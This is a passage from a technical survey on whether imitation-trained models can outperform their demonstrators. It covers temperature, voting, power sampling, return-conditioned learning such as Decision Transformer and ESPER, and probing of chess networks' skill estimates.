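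### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

One demonstrator might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The generalization test has about 65,000 two-step questions like this, whose two facts belong to different demonstrators' clusters.

Each demonstrator in this test knows one cluster and makes no errors. Abreu and colleagues switched to a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and trained it on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-step sentences that each combined two facts from the same cluster. These taught the model the form of two-step questions without revealing the test answers.

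The model could get some answers right through shortcuts. In 8.7% of the questions, the answer also has a direct link to the starting entity. A better shortcut is to always give the most common answer of the right type for the second relation, which scores 20%. The trained model scored 34%. Since no demonstrator could answer these questions, its lead over the 20% baseline can't come from a vote among demonstrators or from following the best-informed one.

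Abreu and colleagues suggest that a network learns to chain single facts because this can take less room than storing every two-step answer separately. An entity with three facts leading to it and four leading away from it takes part in seven single facts but twelve two-step ones, so the two-step answers soon take more room to store. If training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, the network should learn to chain facts once storing the two-step examples would take more room than storing the single facts plus the fixed amount needed for chaining.

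Accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters added two-step examples. But even with 80,000 such examples and 54,500 single facts, the model got two thirds of the test wrong, so either chaining facts is a complex solution for the model to learn or training favours simple solutions only weakly.

More varied wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step sentences made no difference. Written reasoning helped far more, with accuracy above 60% when Abreu and colleagues trained the model to write the intermediate entity before the final answer.

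Writing out the intermediate step turns generalization into selection, because each step then requires only a fact that some demonstrator knows. The model first names the place where Glimmerhold died, which one demonstrator knows. Once "Galadron Abyss" is in the text, the model only has to identify who governs the Abyss, which another demonstrator knows. Without the written step, the network has to retrieve both facts internally and connect them before it produces a word.

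The model answered single-fact questions almost perfectly, so it should have succeeded more often on questions that required two such steps in a row. Abreu and colleagues do not explain why it didn't. They also note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would find something its demonstrators did not already know, even in pieces.

### When nobody knows the demonstrators

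Zhang and colleagues looked for the temperature effect in language models trained on real text. They found that lower temperatures gave better scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about short Wikipedia extracts. They tested several models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, and scored the answers by exact match, by word overlap with the reference answer, and by whether another language model judged the two equivalent.

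This is weaker evidence than the ChessFormer result, where a rating cap limited the demonstrators' strength. The language models learned from text written by many unidentified people, and nobody knows how the best of them would score on SQuAD, so the test can show that a model improves at low temperature but not that it outperforms its demonstrators.

The source of the errors is also unclear. An imperfectly trained network gives some probability to answers that no person would write, and a low temperature removes those as well. The improvement on SQuAD might therefore come partly from removing the network's own errors, and the network could still read much less well than a competent person.

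Both problems also affect the wider research on sharpening, which means making a model's already likely outputs more likely. These studies compare different rules for choosing the same model's answers, but they don't compare the model with the people who wrote its training text.

### Voting over sampled answers

A common way to sharpen a language model is to sample several answers to the same question and let them vote. The model writes out $N$ solutions at a temperature above zero, and a program looks only at their final answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

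$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The sum counts how many solutions end in the answer $y$, and the program returns the answer with the highest count. Researchers call this method self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the original result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the problems when it generated one solution for each, and 74.4% when it generated 40 and the most common answer was used.

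As with the chess players, the right answer needs only a plurality to win the vote, but more votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, so voting does worse than a single sample.

This seems to happen often on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting made results worse on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. For the weaker model, greater agreement among the samples did not mean greater accuracy.

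*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for what correlated errors cost:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes that the $N$ attempts are worth. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The study also tested giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike, but this did not help.

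Using different models doesn't guarantee varied errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models on legal questions scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unlike most work on voting, this study compares the group with its best member, as the definition of transcendence does. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so perfect selection among their answers would have beaten every model.

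### Likely tokens and likely texts

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, so the model may miss the most likely whole text, just as the most popular chess move may not belong to the most popular plan. Another method sharpens the choice between whole texts, favouring those with a high total probability under the model.

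Suppose a model can write four solutions to a problem, each two steps long. One begins with "Factor" and has a probability of 0.40. The other three begin with "Let", continue in different ways and have a probability of 0.20 each. The probability of starting with "Let" is therefore 0.60, although the most likely complete solution begins with "Factor".

At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first step. This gives "Factor" 0.16 and "Let" 0.36, or 31% and 69% after rescaling. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions instead gives 0.16 for the one that begins with "Factor" and 0.04 for each of the others.

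| Solution | Original probability | Each step squared | Whole solution squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor" | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| "Let", first version | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| "Let", second version | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| "Let", third version | 20% | 23% | 14% |

Greedy play starts with "Let", while a rule that picks the likeliest whole solution starts with "Factor".

A vote over final answers may match the result of either rule. If the three solutions that begin with "Let" all give the same number, that number wins with 60%. If they give three different numbers, the answer from "Factor" wins with 40%.

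Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the whole-text approach on language models. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to a complete text $x$, they aim to sample from the power distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Karan and Du mostly used $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25 applied to whole texts. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the knowledge-graph experiments.) The sum over every possible text is impossible to compute, so they approximated the distribution by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours likelier texts. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block. The procedure generates about 8.8 times as many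 tokens as ordinary writing.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The last column is for versions of the models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
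|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it for Phi, without any reward or new training. Karan and Du conclude that models have more ability than ordinary sampling reveals. But a low temperature alone, which also strengthened ChessFormer, produced about 60% to 80% of the gain on MATH500.

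Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several texts in parallel, repeatedly dropping some and copying others. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the rewriting procedure and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

The power distribution itself probably doesn't explain these gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these methods don't come close to sampling from it with a realistic amount of computing. In practice, they search for likely texts and keep the best ones. A much simpler rule did almost as well. It writes 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four likeliest. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

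Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. For a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, this gave the best result of any method, 78.4% on MATH500. The base version of Qwen collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the most likely text may be a short one that skips the reasoning. At 0.9 per token, a text of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003.

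Favouring likely texts can also make voting less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) sampled eight solutions to each problem with three models on three tests. A plain vote, or a similar consensus rule for programs, beat a single solution in all nine combinations of model and test. Weighting each solution by the cube of its probability, which imitates power sampling with $\alpha = 4$, did worse than the plain vote in seven of the nine. In the worst case, accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single solution.

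With cubed weights, a solution twice as likely as another counts eight times as much, so one fluent but wrong solution can outweigh several correct ones. This happens in the two-step example if the three solutions that begin with "Let" share the correct answer.

### How a model can improve without new information

Sharpening uses only the model's own output, so it can't add information to the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* why it can still improve the answers. A model can easily compute the probability of a given text, but finding the most likely of all possible texts can be extremely hard. A good answer may therefore have the highest probability and still rarely appear, and sharpening does the extra computation needed to find it.

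Huang and colleagues prove that greedy play finds the most likely text whenever the model gives that text a probability above one half. Each token in such a text must have more than half the probability at its own step, so greedy play always picks it. In the two-step example, the best solution had a probability of only 0.40, and greedy play missed it.

When the likeliest text has a probability below one half, the simplest remedy is to sample many texts and keep the likeliest. The number of samples needed depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, the probability that the model gives to the text being sought. A text with a probability of 2% appears about once in 50 samples. In practice, sampling won't find a text with a probability of one in a billion, even though the model would rate it highest if somebody supplied it.

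Huang and colleagues tested the method with seven models on six sets of questions, drawing 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and keeping the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved every model on at least one set of questions but made some combinations worse. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide, and in other cases the rule picked answers too short to contain the necessary reasoning. Voting over the same 50 answers generally brought larger gains than choosing the most probable one.

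Finally, they trained some of the models on their own most likely answers, to get the benefit without sampling 50 times for each question. Compared with greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by about 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by less than 2% on school mathematics. The retrained model made these gains at a temperature of 1, where a perfect imitator can't beat its best demonstrator. But its demonstrator is now the procedure that picked the most likely of 50 answers, rather than the original model sampling at random.

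## Asking for better results than the data contains

Voting and low temperatures only choose among the actions a model already rates likely. Outcome conditioning adds the result of each episode (a complete game or attempt) to the training data. The network receives this result as an input and learns to predict what the demonstrator did. After training, a user enters a good result, and the network predicts what a demonstrator who got that result would have done.

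The rating inputs of Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 work in much the same way. But a rating is based on many games, while the outcome of a single episode may depend heavily on luck.

### The return still to come

The idea dates from 2019 and became widely known through Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. Reinforcement learning usually trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. Chen and colleagues treated the problem as prediction instead. At each step of an episode, their transformer receives the return-to-go and the current situation, and it learns to predict the action that followed. The return-to-go is all the reward from that step to the end:

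$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The user chooses the first return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the user asks for 90 points and the first action earns 5, the next request is for 85. *RvS* (2021), which puts many such methods into one framework, also covers networks that receive a goal to reach instead of a score.

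In this training, the network learns equally from episodes with high and low returns, and a user can ask for a bad result as well as a good one.

In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a player has to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and reach a door in a third. The demonstrator moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these episodes, a plain imitator succeeded 1.6% of the time, while Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success.

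Decision Transformer easily beat its demonstrator under the definition of transcendence, which compares average scores. But about 300 of the recorded episodes had succeeded, and a network that copied only those did just as well, at 95.1%. Beating the demonstrators' average is therefore much easier than beating the best episode they recorded.

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on eight datasets from simulated robots, where a score of 100 represents an expert. Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. A network that copied only the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, and one that copied all of it averaged 39.5. With plenty of data, asking for a high return worked about as well as copying only the best episodes.

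When data is scarce, keeping only the best examples can leave too few to learn from. On the Atari game Breakout, Decision Transformer scored 268 on a scale where 100 represents a professional player. A network that copied all the data scored 139, and one that copied only the best tenth scored 29. Poor episodes still contain information about how the game works, and conditioning lets the model learn from it.

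### How a request changes the probabilities

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfect learner with unlimited data would do. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrators take action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested result. By Bayes' rule,

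$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction is how often the result follows this action, divided by how often it follows in this situation overall. Actions that lead to the requested result more often than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for results on a continuous scale.

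Suppose 60% of players choose move A, which wins 30% of the time, and 40% choose B, which wins 60% of the time. Overall, the players win 42% of their games. If a model trained on these games is asked for a win, A's probability becomes $0.6 \times 0.3 / 0.42$, or 43%, and B's becomes 57%. The model wins 47% of the time if it samples from these new probabilities, and 60% if it always chooses the likelier move.

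Greedy play without the request would choose A and win only 30% of the time. So outcome conditioning, unlike a vote, can overcome a mistake that most demonstrators share. In the earlier example, where two players each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make the same blunder, requesting a reward of 1 puts all the probability on the good move. The extra information comes from the recorded results, which in effect label the good moves.

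However, an action that no demonstrator takes in a given situation has $\beta = 0$, and its probability stays at zero whatever the request. Anything new the model does must come from combining familiar actions in a new order.

### Joining pieces of poor routes

Chen and colleagues illustrated this by looking for the shortest route through a network of points. Suppose one recorded walk goes from A through B, C and D to the goal, and another goes from E through F and B to the goal. The shortest route from A takes two steps, first to B and then to the goal, but neither walk contains it.

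Decision Transformer's usual procedure has trouble here. The only walk from A took four steps. If the user asks for four, the program lowers the target to three at B, and the network follows the first walk on to C. If the user asks for two, the training data contains no example of that result from A.

For this task, Chen and colleagues had the network predict the result itself at every point, with a preference for short routes. At A, it predicts four steps and moves to B. At B, the recorded walks took three more steps or one, so the network can choose one and go straight to the goal. The probability of choosing $k$ remaining steps is proportional to

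$$P_{\text{network}}(k) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

where $T$ is the maximum length of a walk. With $T = 10$, if the network rates one step and three steps equally likely, the preference makes it choose one step about 90% of the time.

A network trained on 1,000 random walks of ten steps among 20 points produced routes close to the shortest possible. Of these routes, 15.8% were new combinations of pieces from worse walks. For the rest, the network could largely rely on a stretch of a single walk.

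Researchers call this joining of pieces stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that outcome conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data, because each training example is labeled with the result of its whole episode. In one of their tests, some recorded paths led from the start to a crossing point and then away from the goal, while others began elsewhere, passed through the same point and reached the goal. A simple network that received only the current position and the requested outcome joined the two kinds of path. Decision Transformer failed because it also receives the path so far, and every recorded path with that beginning had continued away from the goal.

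When they added a third set of paths, which led from the start in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the demonstrators' usual direction until it reached a place where the request was informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers later variants designed to stitch better.

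### When the good result was luck

Bayes' rule reweights actions by how often a result followed them, which can be very different from how good the actions are. In an example like those in Brandfonbrener et al., a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators choose each action half the time and average 0.5. If a user asks for a reward of 1, the network always chooses the gamble, because the safe action never gave exactly 1. It then averages 0.1, much less than the demonstrators.

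Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know to ask for it. Sometimes no request will make the network reliably choose the best action. Suppose the only results are winning and losing, and the demonstrators choose a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The good action wins 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. Each action then accounts for half of all wins, so a network asked for a win chooses each half the time. It wins 50% of the time, which is better than the demonstrators' 18% but far below the 90% it would get by always choosing the good action.

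Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a case with three actions that the demonstrator chooses equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Of the episodes that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the second action. A network asked for 1 therefore earns

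$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

on average, although an action that always earns 1 is available. More data won't help, because the network has learned the proportions correctly.

Greedy play would help here, since the safe action is the more likely of the two. It wouldn't help in the first example, where the safe action has zero probability under the request. These failures suggest that the network doesn't select actions to earn the reward. A program that did would take the action that always yields 1, whereas this network reproduces what demonstrators did in the episodes that happened to earn 1.

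Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how much randomness the method can tolerate. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, each step has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of departing from its predictable course, and at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earned the requested return. If the program also subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives, a perfect learner falls short of the request by at most

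$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 points. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 12 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 10 points available. Without randomness, the network earns exactly what the user asks for, provided that the data contain it.

The data may hardly ever contain the requested result. Even without randomness, Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of $H$ steps where any useful request needs about $10^{H/2}$ recorded episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that learn from individual steps and work backwards from their rewards don't need complete successful episodes.

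Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help to predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. In the gambling example, each action gets its own group, so only the safe action is labeled 1.

In Connect Four, ESPER faced an opponent that played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a player who only played in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. ESPER scored 0.99 out of a possible 1. The score for ordinary return conditioning is 0.8 in the paper's table but at most 0.2 in its text, so the size of the improvement is unclear. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time and return conditioning 57%. ESPER's predicted success rates there matched those of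 the programs that had supplied the data, so it may have only reproduced the best demonstrator's play.

Chess has no built-in randomness, but whether a trap works depends on the opponent. A network conditioned on winning would give extra weight to bad traps that opponents happened to fall into. A rating already averages results over many opponents, much like ESPER's labels, so conditioning on a high rating should largely avoid the problem.

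### Beyond the best recorded result

When the requested result is better than any in the data, $P(g \mid s) = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. A real network still produces an answer, but only by extrapolating from the results it was trained on.

Chen and colleagues report that Decision Transformer can sometimes do this, and give the Atari game Seaquest as an example. They asked for about five times the highest return in the data, and the network scored 1,129 points on average. But a network trained without returns scored 969, and the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of that score therefore came from ordinary copying.

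Brandfonbrener and colleagues found no such extrapolation in their controlled tests. In the test where the simple network reached the goal, the user had asked for a return that no recorded path from the start had earned, and the network just followed the demonstrators' usual behaviour. Siu and Istead similarly found that when they requested chess ratings far below those in the training data, the model drifted back towards stronger play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best episodes in the data fundamentally limit outcome conditioning.

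### Forty-one Atari games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. The demonstrators were programs that had each learned one game by reinforcement learning, and the data covered their play from beginner to expert. The network did not play the games during its own training.

Instead of relying on a user to know what score to request in each game, the network predicts how likely each return is. The program then picks one, with extra weight on high returns:

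$$\log P_\theta(R) + 10\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the range, −20 and 100. A return 12 points higher gets 2.7 times the weight, and one 60 points higher gets about 150 times the weight. A return to which the network assigns very little probability is still unlikely to be chosen, so the requested return stays high but plausible. The program makes a new request at every step.

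The network outperformed the average of its training data, scoring 126% of human level compared with 101% for the data. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games' scores. The network also beat a plain imitator in 31 of the 41 games.

The evidence that it beat the best demonstrators is less complete. Lee and colleagues compared the network's three best attempts at each game with the highest score in the training data, and found significant improvements in several games. The data contained about 100 million steps of play per game, so beating its highest score in far fewer attempts is a good sign. But comparing best attempts doesn't show that the network's average score exceeded the strongest demonstrator's, as transcendence requires. Networks that specialized in one game also remained stronger overall.

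Keeping the poor episodes helped here too. A smaller version trained on all the data outperformed a plain imitator trained on only the best tenth. Atari games involve little randomness, so this success doesn't contradict Paster and colleagues. The method still needs rewards, both to label the episodes and to train the original demonstrators. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) describes a way to set each game's request from the recorded data, and reports better play across many Atari games with no further training.

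### Ratings and results in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1.4 million games between people rated above 3500, the top 22% of players. The networks received each player's rating during training, and when the networks played, the researchers set the rating to the highest value. They note that this resembles return conditioning, with the rating in place of the reward.

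They also tried conditioning on the result of the game, but this did no better than their standard imitator, which already had the rating input. One possible reason is that a single win is weak evidence that any one action was good. The matchmaking system pairs players of similar strength, so each wins about half the time. If an action raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, conditioning on a win multiplies its probability by only 1.02. A game contains more than a thousand actions, and the opponent's mistakes also influence the result.

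Copying only the strongest players didn't work well either. The table gives win rates against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Each game counts as two episodes, one per player.

| Training data | Episodes | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Only players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only wins by players above 6000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| Everyone, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

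Training on better demonstrators produced a weaker network when there were too few of them. A rating input can avoid this problem because the network can learn the basics from everyone and still imitate the best. But Mathieu and colleagues' main experiments don't include a network without the rating input, so they don't show how much it contributed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the standard imitator's win rate from 84% to 88%, consistent with the chess results.

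This study doesn't establish that the imitators beat their best demonstrators, or even their average one, because the imitators played only against programs. The standard imitator used ratings but no rewards. Mathieu and colleagues' best agents used game results to learn how promising each situation was and then to improve on the imitator's choices. Even these agents were far weaker than the final version of AlphaStar, which had also trained by playing games.

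### A robot that practises

Comparing what happened with what was expected can give a fairer measure of single actions. The robotics company Physical Intelligence does this in π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a separate network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If the estimate falls from 100 to 70 over ten steps, the robot is 20 steps further along than expected, so those actions have an advantage of 20.

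The training program turns each advantage into a yes-or-no label and gives it to the robot's network as an input. When the robot acts, the network always receives the label for better-than-expected actions. By Bayes' rule, this favours actions that are more common among better-than-expected actions than in the data as a whole. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that such a policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. Return conditioning lacks this guarantee, as the gambling examples show. The proof uses true advantages, which average over luck, but the robot has only estimates.

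The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. It then practises the task itself, while people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

These gains are measured against the robot's performance without the method, so they don't establish that the robot outperforms its human demonstrators, though Amin and colleagues give that as an aim. π\*0.6 also learns from rewards, practice and corrections, so its training goes well beyond pure imitation. ChessFormer is a counterexample to the common view, which Amin and colleagues state, that imitation alone can at best match its demonstrations.

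### Estimating skill without labels

Many datasets record who did what but not how well it went. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) estimates each demonstrator's skill in each situation while training the imitator. The imitator can then learn mostly from the demonstrators who are good at handling that situation. This method selects for skill without requiring skilled demonstrators to have supplied more of the data than weaker ones.

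Their method can work without labels because it assumes that unskilled demonstrators act at random. Frequent agreement is then a sign of skill, because in a position with many possible moves, two players who usually find the best one will often agree, while a player who guesses will rarely agree with anybody.

Beliaev and colleagues report that their imitator can outperform even the best demonstrator. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, with an average improvement of 7% and a maximum of 60%. It needs neither rewards nor practice, so it is the closest of this section's methods to pure imitation. But like greedy play, it is vulnerable to mistakes that players share. If weak players make the same tempting mistake, they also agree with one another, and the method could take them for experts.

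In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) address mistakes that all the demonstrators share. They treat every demonstrator as a mixture of the same good way of acting and the same bad way, and train a network to guess who supplied each action. Suppose one player acts well 80% of the time and another 30%, and both supply equal amounts of data. The first player then supplied 73% of the good actions ($0.8/1.1$) but only 22% of the bad ones ($0.2/0.9$), so an action that probably came from the first player is probably good.

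You can't tell from the data alone which group of actions is the good one. The data would look exactly the same if the two groups were swapped and the first player acted well 20% of the time and the second 70%. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge a few actions, though in principle one is enough.

Their method then lets the agent practise, using the estimated quality of each action as the reward. This also goes beyond pure imitation, although the agent never receives the true reward. In the hardest tests, no demonstrator acted well more than about 15% of the time. Pan and colleagues report that the agent still performed about as well as agents trained only on the good demonstrations, which would put it far above every individual demonstrator. The good actions were all in the data, though, and the method succeeded by finding them.

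## What the networks compute when the skill setting changes

Beliaev and colleagues built a step into their program that estimates each demonstrator's skill. Karvonen found that text-only chess networks can learn to estimate skill without such a step, even though they never receive a rating. Other researchers have studied what changes inside Maia-2 and Maia-3, which do receive a rating, when that rating changes. Their results help show whether better play comes from a vote among demonstrators, from imitating stronger demonstrators, or from the network's own calculation.

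### Reading skill from the moves

At each layer, Karvonen's network turns the game so far into a list of 512 numbers, its internal state. He used linear probes, which classify the game from a weighted sum of these numbers. A linear probe can do very little computation, so high accuracy suggests that the network has already computed the answer.

Karvonen first tested whether the network keeps track of the board. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. The probes were right 99.6% of the time on new games, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random parameters. To test whether the network uses this information, he picked a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the internal state, leaving the game text unchanged. This edit should make the network play as if the piece were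 gone. The share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% before the edit to 92.0% after it.

A skill probe trained to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on a random network. When predicting exact ratings, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network, so the estimate is fairly coarse.

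Karvonen then changed the estimate. He averaged the internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and took the difference as a skill vector $v$. Adding a multiple of it to the internal state $x$,

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

should make the network play as if the game were between stronger players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the larger network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish over 5,000 games.

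| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

By the Elo formula, adding the vector raised playing strength by about 23 points in normal games and about 230 points after a random start. Subtracting it in normal games lowered playing strength by about 490 points.

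Twenty random moves look like very bad play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that opened this way as low-skill. The network seems to have continued these games as weak players would, although it could play much better. There was less to gain in normal games, probably because the players the network learned from were, on average, stronger than it was.

### Do good moves lead to more good moves?

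This suggests a second explanation for the strength of greedy play. A text-only network's input includes its own earlier moves. When greedy play avoids a blunder, the game looks more like a stronger player's, so the network may predict stronger moves. Its play would improve partly because it was imitating better players.

The averaging formula can describe this if the weights depend on the game so far. Let $h$ be the moves already played, $y_t$ the move in position $x_t$, and $w_i$ demonstrator $i$'s share of the data. A perfect learner predicts

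$$P(y \mid x, h) = \sum_i w_i(h)\, f_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i(h) \propto w_i \prod_t f_i(y_t \mid x_t)$$

so demonstrators who would probably have played the earlier moves count for more. Suppose half the players find a sound move 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the network starts by finding it 80% of the time. After ten sound moves, the odds are about 12 to 1 that it is continuing a stronger player's game, and its success rate rises to 88.5%. If its first move is a mistake, the rate falls to 75%.

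*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a system designed to do something similar. It has a separate model for each skill level and adds up how improbable the player's moves so far are under each one. It then predicts the player's next moves using the model with the lowest total.

On its own, this mechanism shouldn't take a network far past its best demonstrators, because a weighted average can't give a move a higher probability than every demonstrator does. It might get somewhat further because a player rated 1000 sometimes plays a game at the level of a 1300, and a network that always continued such games would play above 1000. Estimating skill could also complement greedy play by giving the strongest demonstrators more weight.

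Karvonen's figures suggest that the network's estimate of skill matters more at high temperatures. Adding the skill vector gained only 23 points in normal games, while ChessFormer 1000 exceeded its rating cap by 450 or more. But subtracting the vector lost hundreds of points. A network that samples its moves may blunder, lower its estimate of the player's skill and then blunder more often. Low temperatures would prevent this. ChessFormer learned from weaker players than Karvonen's network did, so changing its skill estimate could have a different effect.

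An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using pairs of games that reach the same position, one through sound moves and one through mistakes. The network would choose its next move in each game at both a low and a high temperature. It would be evidence of denoising if the network chose better moves at the lower temperature given the same game history, and evidence that it had estimated a higher skill if it chose better moves after the sound history at the same temperature. The experimenter could also use Karvonen's vector to keep the skill estimate constant while lowering the temperature over whole games. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

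Zhang and colleagues did half of the first test when they measured ChessFormer's "favor". They compared temperatures in the same positions with the same history, so differences in history can't explain the gain they found. But all the histories came from nearly greedy games, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the network would have played after a history with more mistakes.

Other models provide indirect evidence that denoising is enough. Maia 1100 was trained on games from a narrow rating band, so it had little variation in skill to detect, yet it played above that band in Allie's trial. Allie receives the players' ratings, so it has less need to estimate skill, but Zhang, Jacob and colleagues still got better results from greedy play against 2500-rated opponents.

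A cleaner test would use Maia-2, which receives no earlier moves. If it played games at a fixed rating and several temperatures, any gain could hardly come from inferring higher skill from its own earlier good moves. The position might still indicate skill to some extent, since many undefended pieces suggest weak players.

### Maia-2 detects threats that it doesn't act on

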